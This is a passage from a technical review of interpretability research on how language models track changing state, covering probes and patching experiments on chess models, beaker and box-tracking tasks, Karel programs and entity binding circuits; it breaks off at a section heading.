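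The main result still holds after excluding unmoved pieces and empty squares, which lowers the linear probe's score after the sixth layer only from 0.99 to 0.98. A probe on an untrained network scores 0.26. The accuracies in Karvonen's first paper do not include this correction, so in that paper the comparison with untrained networks is more informative than the raw percentages.

### Deleting a piece

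Karvonen also tested whether the models use the board that the probes find. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece and square from the residual stream, leaving the game record in the input unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

| | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
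|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The starting figure is low, at about 41%, because the unedited models often move the piece that the edit is meant to remove. An edit could raise the figure just by discouraging moves with that piece, without otherwise changing the model's representation of the board. The drop in legal moves on the original board helps rule this out. In the sixteen-layer model, at least 6.6% of the edited model's moves (92.0 minus 85.4) must be legal only if the piece is missing, for example because another piece moves onto its square. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of moves could be of this kind.

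However, the edits can also affect pieces they don't target. In one example, removing the pawn on c2 erased it from the decoded board but also made the other pawns less distinct. This is probably because the directions overlap. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 directions, which can't all be perpendicular in a 512-dimensional space. The success rate also depends on the strength of the edit. It rose to about 98% when Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move and counted a success if any of them worked.

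He also edited the eight-layer model one layer at a time:

| Layer edited | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Edits to the first two layers do worse than no edit at all, so they mostly damage the computation. An edit after the last layer has almost no effect. Edits work best at the fifth layer, before the probes reach their highest accuracy, so later layers seem to start using the board while the model's representation of it is still improving. Karvonen calls this layer "layer 4" in a caption, so he sometimes counts from zero, and the probe's peak at "layer 6" might be at the seventh layer. Edits would still work best before the peak.

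Balogh and Jelasity (2026) are more sceptical in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 twelve-layer chess models and found that in most of them the decoded board had no causal role in predicting the next token. For their Lichess model with the standard training objective, the probe got 97.0% of squares right, but only 91.8% when they counted just the squares where either the true board or the decoded board had a piece. When they chose opposing moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible, most of the illegal moves that models trained on large datasets then made were also illegal on the decoded board.

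This is good evidence that a correct board does not guarantee a legal move, but it conflicts with Karvonen's results less than it appears to. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also failed. As in the Othello models, the board could still be readable there after the middle layers have used it. Their finding that attacks on the decoded board are weak also depends on what counts as a failure. For the standard model trained on 10 million random games, these attacks succeeded in 54% of games, while random moves succeeded in 67%. But most of those failures were wrong predictions that the game had ended. Counting only illegal moves, the attacks did slightly better than random moves, at 13.4% against 9.3%.

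### Notation as a query

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) tested a model's board state without probes. It wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, with one token per square, so "g1f3" became "g1" and "f3". If the record stops after a starting square, the model has to predict where the piece on that square goes. For example, after "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1", the piece on f1 is a bishop, which can reach e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model predicts g1, it may have the wrong piece on f1, and if it predicts g2, it may have missed the pawn there.

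To test whether a model could locate a piece, Toshniwal and colleagues added piece letters to a random share of the moves in its training data. They then tested it with ordinary game records, each followed by a single piece letter. After the same six moves and the letter "N", the model should output f3 or b1, the squares of White's two knights.

The tests used twelve-layer models and positions 51 to 100 moves into a game, leaving out pawns. With 200,000 training games, the model predicted a correct location 100% of the time for the type of piece that moved next in the real game, and 99.6% of the time for other types. With 15,000 games, the figures were 91.3% and 89.3%. Predicting legal destinations was harder. A model trained on 200,000 games without piece letters predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece that actually moved, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces. Doubling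 the number of layers to 24, in a wider model, raised these figures only to 98.2% and 94.6%.

Because the answer is the model's own output, the model must use the information. But each query concerns one piece or one type of piece, and a network that looked up only that part of the board would answer just as well as one that had computed the whole board. The method also doesn't tell us anything about layers.

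Toshniwal and colleagues avoided standard notation because a letter such as "B" does not specify which bishop is meant. In standard notation, "Nf3" gives the piece and its new square, so the network has to infer which knight could have reached f3 and mark its old square as empty. When the same move is written as "g1 f3", both squares are given, but the network has to track which piece was on g1.

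One of their experiments bears on whether the network carries the board forward. The next board depends only on the current board and the move, so a network that carried the board would have little need to reread old moves. They trained a version that could attend only to the last 50 tokens, about 25 moves. With 50,000 training games, the share of predicted destination squares that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. This suggests that the unrestricted network rebuilds part of the board from older moves. The restricted model can still pass information from position to position, layer by layer, which may explain how it reaches 86%. With 200,000 games the reported drop is smaller, from 97.7% to 95.8%, but that row of the results table matches another architecture's in all five columns, so one of the two may be a copying error.

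### Chess in general-purpose language models

The evidence for larger models is thinner. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, gave ordinary chess records to two general-purpose models without further training. Linear probes for 737 facts such as "my knight is on f3" worked best about a third of the way up Qwen2.5-32B (layer 20 of 64) and three quarters of the way up Mistral-Small-24B (layer 30 of 40). The median probe was 96.6% accurate in Qwen and 88.7% in Mistral, on data balanced so that guessing would score about 50%. These figures are not comparable with Karvonen's because the probes were tested on yes-or-no questions. Modenbach also does not correct for unmoved pieces.

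General-purpose models also split text in ways that don't suit chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports that the tokenizer represents square names inconsistently, and its method adds a dedicated token for every square and piece type. Without such tokens, the token that completes a move can vary between moves, so a researcher who always probes the same kind of token may read some board states mid-move.

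In a sample answer from Modenbach's paper, the model lists white knights on both d6 and b7, and white bishops on both b2 and e5. In the game, a single knight had moved from d6 to b7 and a single bishop from b2 to e5, so the model listed both the old and the new squares. Standard notation makes this mistake easy because it records every square a piece moves to but usually omits the one it came from.

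## State stored where an entity is mentioned

A language model could store the state of each entity at the words that mention it. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found vectors at the positions of entities and their attributes that mark which ones belong together. Facts that change are harder to store this way, because a left-to-right transformer can't revise the vectors at an earlier word.

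### Beakers and rooms

Much of the evidence that language models store an entity's changing state where the entity is mentioned comes from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). The paper uses texts from two datasets, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text gives the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has ...") and continues with human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates text games, whose transcripts describe a room and then give a player's actions and the game's responses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, BART-base and T5-base, to continue such texts, then froze the models and trained linear probes.

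The probe classifies statements such as "the second beaker has 3 red". The model itself encodes each statement, and the probe compares the result with the model's vectors for the relevant entity. In Alchemy, the probe tests for a beaker's final contents in the vectors at the words that gave its initial contents. In TextWorld, it averages the vectors over all mentions of an object and can also output "unknown", since the player may not have explored everything. The following table gives the percentage of entities, and of complete states, that the probe got entirely right.

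| | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, complete states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, complete states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No model, assuming no change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| No model, most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

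In Alchemy, the probe is far more accurate than always guessing the most frequent final state, but that baseline is weak because the probe reads words that state the initial contents. Guessing that nothing changed gets 62.7% of beakers right, and a probe on an untrained network gets 64.9%, so the trained models add only about ten points.

The BART probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that the instructions left unchanged and 44.6% of those they changed. It therefore got about 55% of the changed beakers right, whereas always guessing "no change" would get none right. However, every wrong answer was either the beaker's initial contents (36.8%) or "empty" (63.2%). If many of the changed beakers ended up empty, the probe could have scored well on them by detecting only that they had been emptied.

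The vectors probably hold more than a linear probe can read. Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the same vectors, and it got 53.5% of complete states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. The decoder is large enough to work out some of the state on its own, but it got no complete states right when the vectors came from an untrained encoder.

### Which words hold the state

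To find out where the information is, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each word of the opening description in Alchemy. A beaker's final contents were easiest to read at the words that described that beaker, especially the colour word. Probes at the words for any other beaker barely beat the 32.4% baseline.

In TextWorld, state is much less concentrated at an entity's own mentions and is spread over much of the text. Reading an object's state from the mentions of a different, randomly chosen object lowered accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2% for T5 and from 91.3% to 88.9% for BART. The object's last mention was slightly more informative than its first (97.6% against 95.9% in T5).

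Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use the state at these words. They wrote pairs of synthetic Alchemy texts with identical opening descriptions but different final instructions. For example, one text emptied the first beaker and the other emptied the second. They then replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker's opening description with those from the other text. The edited encoding corresponds to no real input, but if the vectors hold the state, the model should treat both beakers as empty.

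After the edit, 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% before. For BART, the share rose from 20.4% to 57.7%. This is good evidence that the models read a beaker's final state, or at least whether it is empty, from the words that introduced it.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated language models on Alchemy by their predictions instead of by probes, and its less favourable results conflict with those of Li and colleagues. Giving the models the true world state during training also improved their language modelling, which suggests that ordinary training leaves part of the state untracked or unused.

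### Encoders that see the whole text

Unlike the models in the previous sections, BART and T5 each have an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which generates the output. This matters for claims about position because attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so the vector for "green" in the opening description can draw on an instruction to drain the beaker four sentences later.

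In a left-to-right model, two texts with the same opening get identical vectors for that opening, as *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) points out, so the edit that worked in BART and T5 would change nothing. A probe also couldn't find the final contents of a beaker in the opening description, except by guessing.

Giving the model the text twice removes the obstacle. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains that every token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. A left-to-right model could then store a beaker's final contents at the second copy of its description. It would take fairly little effort to repeat the Alchemy experiment in this form and check whether current language models also store the state there.

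Every layer of the encoder in BART and T5 processes all the words at once, so the finding about these models, though sound, isn't evidence that they update the state as each sentence arrives. When an instruction is added, the encoder rebuilds the state by processing the whole text again without using the old encoding, and the vectors at the old words change.

The encoder is still eager in that it computes the beakers' contents before the decoder has picked a beaker for the next instruction. But finding out what a left-to-right model computes at a mention, when it has access only to the text so far, requires different experiments.

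### Program states in a left-to-right model

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter left-to-right transformer from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of input and output grids, then a program of six to ten operations that turned each input into its output. Each operation updated the state by moving or turning the robot, or by making it put down or pick up a marker. The training text never showed the grids between operations. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new grid pairs.

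Jin and Rinard probed the model for three facts about the robot while the model wrote a program: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They scored the probes by the geometric mean of the three accuracies. They averaged the activations over all layers, so the results concern only token positions.

They use "current" state to mean the state after the operation that the model is about to write. The following table counts states from the last operation in the input instead. The last two columns come from a further test, in which they blanked out the output grids and fed the model a program it had not written.

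| State of the robot | Linear probe | Two-layer probe | Linear, outputs blank | Two-layer, outputs blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the last operation read | 64.2 | 85.4 | 57.7 | 81.6 |
| after the last operation read | 64.4 | 85.6 | 60.5 | 82.5 |
| after the next operation | 63.2 | 82.3 | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| after two more operations | 61.1 | 79.2 | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| after three more operations | 60.1 | 77.3 | 51.7 | 53.9 |

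In all four columns, the score is highest for the current state, meaning the one produced by the operations read so far. When the output grids are blank, the two-layer probe scores almost 19 points lower on the state after the next operation than on the current state. Blanking the grids lowers the score for the current state by only three points, even though the model never saw blank grids in training. These results are consistent with a model that tracks the robot's state as it reads the program.

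However, the nonlinear probes may be executing the program themselves, using a record of the input grids and operations in the activations. Jin and Rinard tested for this by changing what the operations mean, for example by making "turn right" move the robot forward. They then recomputed the states and trained new probes to read them from the same activations. If the activations held only a record of the inputs and operations, the new probes should do as well as the original ones.

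For the state after the last operation read, reassigning all five operations lowered the linear probe's score from 64.4 to 54.8, but the two-layer probe's only from 85.6 to 82.5. The two-layer probe can therefore recover most of a state that the model had no reason to compute, so its high scores are weak evidence about the model. The linear probe's lower scores are better evidence.

Even the ten-point gap for the linear probe is hard to interpret. In the original language, the two marker operations don't change the robot's position or direction. Under the new meanings, all five operations turn or move it, which makes the altered states harder to work out from a list of operations. Swapping only the left and right turns avoids this problem and gives a gap of 4.5 points. Difficulty can't fully explain the gaps, because both were near zero midway through training and grew as the model learned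 to write correct programs. The model probably does compute some of the robot's state at each program token, but less than the headline scores suggest.

The probes also read the robot's position less accurately in longer programs. The two-layer probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% after one operation to 62.9% after eight. Jin and Rinard attribute this to errors that build up during execution, which would happen if the model updated a stored position. But a model that recomputed the position from a growing list of operations would probably show a similar decline.

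Karel also can't show whether a model tracks state it does not need yet. Every operation involves the same robot, and the choice of the next operation depends on where the robot is, so eager and on-demand computation would look much the same, as in Othello.

### Two characters on one token

A text about several characters separates these possibilities better, because most of its words concern only one character at a time. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, 10,000 texts that each describe eight characters in turn. Each description has four sentences and implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. Bogdan and Lindsey recorded the activations after layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of each sentence. At each full stop, they tried to read the traits of all the characters described so far from the activations there.

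An ordinary linear probe assumes that "brave" has the same direction wherever it appears. To allow for several directions, Bogdan and Lindsey trained K linear classifiers together, which they call slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets. For character e at position t, the predicted distribution over traits is

p_{e,t} = softmax(Σ_k α_{e,t,k} W_k^T h_t), with α_{e,t} = softmax(R_e^T h_t)

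where h_t is the activation, W_k holds the weights of slot k and R_e those of the router. Nothing in the training tells a slot what to specialise in.

One slot learned to read the trait of the character being described almost perfectly, and another learned to read the previous character's trait. The two sets of weights are nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the same vector can hold both traits with little interference. Traits of characters further back were much harder to read, except for the first character's, which remained readable deep into the text.

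Overall accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. These figures look low mostly because Bogdan and Lindsey count every pair of a character and a full stop. Each text has 144 such pairs, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that read those 60 perfectly and guessed the rest would score about 46%, close to the result with two slots. Llama-3.3-70B and a much smaller Qwen model gave similar figures.

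Bogdan and Lindsey then tested how the model uses the copy of the previous character, using short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." When asked who came after Alice, the model uses the copy of Alice on Bob's tokens. Patching those tokens from a list with a different order shifted the answer towards the name that was correct in that list. Patching the attention keys had a larger effect than patching the values, so later positions seem to use the copy mainly as an address for finding Bob. The model also uses the copy to detect that two neighbours have opposite traits. Adding the direction for "the previous character is uncool" to the MLP inputs at the word "cool" made the model more likely to report a conflict.

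The model makes no detectable use of the same copy when the question is about Alice alone. Bogdan and Lindsey patched Bob's tokens from a text in which Alice is tall into one in which nobody is. When the model was asked whether the list includes anyone tall, this patch barely changed its answer, whereas patching Alice's own tokens did change it. The copy also didn't help the model name the tall character. A probe can read Alice's height from Bob's tokens, but the model uses Alice's tokens to answer these questions.

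In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" completes two facts, and a left-to-right model cannot go back and add either to the earlier names. Bogdan and Lindsey paired such sentences with their reverse ("Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks") and had models complete a statement about who prepares or consumes what, without reasoning first. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Only scores above 75% count as success, because a model could reach 75% by storing one of the two facts at each object and guessing the other.

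Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and all did better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". This supports the idea that the difficulty is storing two facts on one token. But the difficult sentences also use an unusual construction, which models may have seen less often. The test measures only answers, so it can't show how the stronger models succeed. They might store both facts at "food", or store one at the full stop.

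The characters' traits never change, so the model never had to update them. In the box texts, several entities change as the text goes on, and Tang and colleagues could not decode the updated contents of the affected boxes from the phrases describing the operations.

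## State assembled when a question is asked

A language model that does not record a box's new contents as it reads each operation can still work them out at the end of the text, when it is clear which box matters. The most detailed evidence for this comes from Tang and colleagues, who also traced several of the models' mistakes to this late computation.

### The seven-box task

Kim and Schuster introduced the task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). Each prompt describes seven boxes, lists operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them, and breaks off in the middle of a sentence about one box. Tang and colleagues used up to twelve operations and 100 possible objects, with at most three objects in a box. They also changed the wording. Kim and Schuster wrote "Box 1 contains the apple", so a model could sometimes answer by finding the same words earlier in the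 text and copying the next one. The new version says "The apple is in Box 1", which rules this out. A prompt in this format looks like this:

> The lamp is in Box 0, the ring is in Box 1, the cup and the shoe are in Box 2, the fork is in Box 3, the drum is in Box 4, the sock is in Box 5, the kite is in Box 6. Remove the shoe from Box 2. Put the pen into Box 3. Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 3. Box 3 contains the

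The model should name the fork, the pen and the lamp, in any order.

This is easier in one respect than the earlier example with three boxes: every operation names the objects it affects, and no two objects share a name. The last phrase that mentions an object therefore always gives its location, and a model can place the lamp in Box 3 without knowing what happened before the last operation. An instruction like "Move everything in Box B to Box C" doesn't name the objects, so the model also has to know what was in Box B.

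GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, shows signs of this shortcut. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) tested it on where an object was after two moves among three boxes, and used patching to find the attention heads that mattered most for the answer. From the final token, these heads attend strongly to the destination named in the object's last move.

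Tang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama trained further on program code, and repeated many of them on the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Neither model is good at the task when the prompt has no instructions or worked examples. CodeLlama named exactly the right objects in 2% to 29% of prompts, excluding empty boxes, depending on how many operations affected the queried box. Llama's accuracy was 26% to 56% with empty boxes included. Two worked examples raised it to 91% for one operation and 57% for seven, but the probing experiments used the text without instructions or examples.

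### Probes at the last word

Tang and colleagues trained separate linear probes on each layer's residual stream at the final "the". For each of the 100 objects, a global probe predicted which of the seven boxes held it, or that none did. A local probe predicted only whether the object was in the queried box, and a mention probe predicted whether the text had mentioned it. The main scores for the global and local probes count only mentioned objects, because "not present" is trivially correct for the rest.

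In CodeLlama, the global probes scored below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes were also accurate, so this position carries information about which objects have been mentioned, but not their locations. Llama showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the information relevant to the queried box when the query appears, and do not keep a running record of all seven boxes.

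The local score is less impressive than it looks. With seven boxes, a mentioned object is in the queried box only about one time in seven, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right roughly 86% of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. CodeLlama's local probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed in it were actually there. A probe that always answered "no" would find none, so the final token holds some information about the queried box, but far from a complete list of its contents.

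The queried box may also account for part of the global score. A probe that could place the objects in that box but had to guess the rest would score about 0.25 (one seventh, plus 12% of the other six sevenths). A score a little above chance is therefore weak evidence that the other boxes are represented there at all.

### Looking for earlier states

A model could start computing the state only after the query and still apply the operations in order, in successive layers at the final token. In the example, Box 3 first holds the fork, then the fork and the pen, and finally the fork, the pen and the lamp. If the model works this way, probes should find these states in that order from earlier to later layers.

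Tang and colleagues found no such order in either model, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. The earlier states were readable at about the same layers as the final state, but less accurately. This would be expected if only the final state were present, because successive states of a box share most of their objects, so a probe for an earlier state would be partly right just by reading the final one. The small networks that Li, Guo and Andreas trained to track permutations do combine updates across layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is less necessary in their own models because the operations name the objects.

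A model may also store a box's new contents at each operation phrase that changes them, with the final token reading them from the last relevant phrase. By the "3" in "Put the pen into Box 3", the model has enough information to determine that the box holds the fork and the pen. In CodeLlama, probes at these box numbers found 29% of the objects present, with 13% precision. In Llama, they found 51%, with 15% precision. Some of these successes may come from the phrase itself, since a probe that read only "pen" from the current operation would find one of the two objects.

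However, Tang and colleagues trained these probes only on the last layer, because the probes at the final "the" worked best near the end of the network. But later tokens cannot attend to the last layer's output, so a state stored there would be of little use to them.

In another experiment, which partly fills this gap, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each object-box pair as "exists", "has been removed" or "does not exist". In the early layers, the probes were accurate for the pair that the current phrase describes. But when they had to classify every pair mentioned so far, their accuracy was close to the one third expected from guessing. This is better evidence against a running record at the box numbers, although they report it only for CodeLlama.

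### What a linear probe could miss

The whole state could still exist in a form these probes can't detect, for example spread over many positions, with the latest contents of each box stored where that box was last mentioned. The probes at the operation phrases test for this, although the problem with layers applies to that test. Tang and colleagues also tried the other tokens of the query phrase and the full stop after the last operation, and got their best results at "the". But they did not train a probe that reads several positions together.

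A probe that combines vectors from many positions would need careful interpretation. If each phrase's vectors encode only that phrase's content, then a state "spread over many positions" is just an indexed transcript, and the probe itself would be tracking the state.

The model could also encode the state nonlinearly, which the probes could have missed because they were all linear. More powerful probes would be a poor test, because they can compute much of a state themselves from a record of the operations, as Jin and Rinard found with programs. A better test would be to change an early operation, patch the activations of the phrases after it, and check whether the answers change for every affected box or only for the box those phrases mention.

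Another limitation is that the models perform poorly. If a model usually gets the answer wrong, its lack of a global state is weak evidence of how a better model would do the task. Llama does much better with worked examples, but it may then use a different mechanism. In CodeLlama, two worked examples largely removed a pattern in which taking an object out of one box affected nearby boxes more than distant ones. The evidence for the finding is therefore strongest for models that are given no worked examples and get many answers wrong.

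### Fetching an object by its place in the text

Without operations, the model only has to find which object the text put in the queried box. Feng and Steinhardt found marks, which they call binding IDs, on entities and their attributes. The model answers a question about an entity by retrieving the attribute with the same ID. When they swapped the activations of two attributes between positions, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity, so the link moved with the activations and did not depend on their position.

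Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the retrieval through the attention heads of Llama-7B, using seven boxes and no operations. In terms of the example, with the operations left out, it works as follows:

1. At the "3" in "the fork is in Box 3", a few heads collect information about that phrase.
2. At the "3" in the question, a second group of heads looks back to the earlier "3" and picks up the position of the object.
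3. At the final "the", a third group copies this position from the "3" in the question.
4. Later heads at "the" use the position to attend to the word "fork", and copy the object from there.

The circuit consists of 72 heads. With the other heads' outputs replaced by averages, it answered 66% of prompts correctly, the same as the full model, while random sets of 72 heads got almost none right. To see what information the middle groups of heads pass on, Prakash and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt that had different boxes and objects. The model then tended to name the object in the corresponding position in the original prompt. So the final token first receives the object's position, and later receives its identity directly from the object's own token.

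In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a similar process in Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what a character believes a container holds. The model labels characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance. At each drink, it also stores the order labels of the matching character and container, which serve as an address. The question supplies a pointer, and attention matches the pointer to the address. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

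Patching at the final colon separated the pointer from the answer. The answer was "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. Patching between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story and the correct answer in neither. Patching after layer 56 gave "tea". The middle layers must therefore hold a pointer to the first drink, and the word itself appears only in later layers. The full tests cover 80 stories, all of which the model answers correctly.

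Part of this work happens before the question. Prakash and colleagues point out that it helps to store an address with each drink, because the earlier text doesn't determine which one a later sentence will ask about. The model does the lookup only when the question is asked.

Models also use labels other than position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that the positional signal works well for the first and last items in a list but becomes diffuse in the middle. The models compensate with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it belongs with, and a reflexive one, which points directly at the item. A model with only a vague position for the fork could still find it through the "3" it appears with.

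### Putting, removing and moving

Operations add to this index instead of rewriting a list of contents. Based on the findings of Tang and colleagues, the phrases that matter in the example would work roughly like this:

| Phrase | Information at its tokens | Effect at the final "the" |
|---|---|---|
| the fork is in Box 3 | link between fork and Box 3 | raises "fork" |
| Remove the shoe from Box 2 | removal tag on "shoe" | lowers "shoe", whichever box is queried |
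| Put the pen into Box 3 | link between pen and Box 3 | raises "pen" |
| Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 3 | removal tag on "lamp", link between lamp and Box 3 | lowers "lamp" and raises it |

None of these steps requires the contents of Box 3 at any earlier point.

CodeLlama processes a "put" sentence much like another line of the description. Tang and colleagues found a circuit for each, made up of four groups of heads with the same roles as in Llama-7B. The two circuits share many of the heads that work at the final token, and they pass positions through the same subspace of the residual stream. The heads that first link the object to its box are mostly different, but they do the same job, since each set works well in the other circuit.

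When a box held some objects from the initial description and a "put" sentence added another, CodeLlama's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but its complete answer was right only 19% of the time. It usually listed either the original contents or the added object, rarely both. This error would be more likely from a model that retrieves objects phrase by phrase than from one that reads an up-to-date list of the box's contents.

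Removal is harder to study because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the shoe from Box 2". The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the removed object gained less than the others, so it dropped in the ranking. It also dropped when the prompt asked about a different box, though not as far.

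The probes for pairs of objects and boxes helped to locate the cause. In roughly layers 5 to 10, they could detect that an object had been removed, both at its name and at the box number in the removal sentence. Tang and colleagues then erased this information one token at a time. Erasing it at the object's name, in early layers, made the model include the object in its answer again. Erasing it at the box number did not, even across many layers. The model therefore appears to use only the information at the object's name.

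This tag is not specific to a box. In "Remove the shoe from Box 2", the object comes before the box, so the vector at "shoe" can't record which box the sentence is about. This word order may partly explain why the tag is general. Prompting with "From Box 2, remove the shoe" would show whether the tag becomes more specific when the box comes first. A general tag does no harm in the standard task, since there is only one shoe.

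Tang and colleagues treat a move as a removal plus a put, and erasing the corresponding information in "move" sentences had similar effects. But the tag on "lamp" should also make the lamp a less likely answer for Box 3, where it now is, so the new link has to outweigh the tag. They don't work out how the two combine. They also could not find how the tag reaches the final token. Patching the entire removal sentence to redirect the tag to another object worked only about 15% of the time.

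### Three predicted failures

If removal applies everywhere, a model should fail on prompts where an object ought to stay in one box after a removal from another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such cases:

- The text removes an object from a box that never held it. The hat is in Box 3, the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
- Two boxes hold objects with the same name. Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 before asking about Box 3.
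- The text removes an object and then puts it into another box, which is the one in question.

The table below shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag at the object's name restored it in the failed prompts. The repair figures are for the best single layer.

| | CodeLlama, left out | CodeLlama, repaired | Llama, left out | Llama, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
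| Removed from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same name in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removed, then put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The failure rates alone would be weak evidence, because CodeLlama often omits objects even when nothing has been removed. The repairs show that the tag caused many of the omissions, but after the repair CodeLlama would still fail on about 29%, 15% and 47% of all prompts in the three cases.

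The case with two pills is the clearest because it has only one sensible reading, and CodeLlama still gets more than half of the prompts wrong. The hat case is less clear because the instruction to remove the hat from a box that does not contain it is contradictory, and a reader might reasonably take it to mean that the hat is gone.

Llama's result for objects that are removed and put back doesn't fit a purely global tag. Llama made this mistake in only about three of the 300 prompts, too few for its 50% repair rate to be meaningful. It must somehow let a later "put" override an earlier removal, although it still drops the second pill in a quarter of prompts. In CodeLlama, erasing the tag helps least for objects that are put back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to get the order of the operations right, which erasing a tag cannot fix.

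### Swaps that name no objects

An operation that names only boxes is a harder test of retrieval on demand. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used prompts with three boxes. In one example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the question is what Box R contains. Box R now holds the sock, so looking for the last phrase that mentions the sock would give the wrong box, S.

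The model could rewrite both links as soon as it reads the swap, or it could leave them alone and apply the swap when it answers. With the second method, if R has binding ID 0 and S has ID 1, the model would start from R's ID, change 0 to 1 because of the swap, and fetch the object with ID 1, the sock. Oh and Demberg find evidence for this method, which they call retrieval conditioned rebinding, in two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

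In patching experiments, Oh and Demberg found that information about the sock travels directly from its original mention to the answer in later layers, while information about the boxes passes through the swap sentence. They count the direct route as evidence against an updated state. But a model could keep an updated state as a table of pointers, with "Box R now has ID 1" stored at the swap sentence, and still fetch the sock from its original mention.

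Oh and Demberg addressed this better in a second experiment. They patched the full stop after the swap sentence and then asked about each box. If that position held the whole new arrangement, the answers for all the boxes should have followed the patch, but the effect was mostly limited to one box. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box, but this is less informative because by then the model has read the question and may already hold the answer. The experiment covers only one token of the swap sentence, so separate pointers at the words "Box R" and "Box S" remain possible.

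The circuit Oh and Demberg found in Gemma-9B uses 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. It answers 89% of prompts correctly when the choice is limited to the objects in the text, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads at the final colon seems to select which position to read from. When Oh and Demberg took these heads' attention weights from a prompt whose answer was the first object and copied them into the original prompt, the model's score for "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, rose sharply.

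They also tested whether these heads work by matching IDs. Shifting the heads' query vectors from one ID towards another changed which ID received the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. Shifting the keys as well largely cancelled the effect, as expected if queries and keys have to match. In the Llama models, shifting the queries did almost nothing and the effects did not cancel, so the matching account is well supported only for Gemma-9B. Oh and Demberg got similar patching results with more boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap, but they did not test a question whose answer depends on several swaps in a row.

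### Sums worked out at the last token

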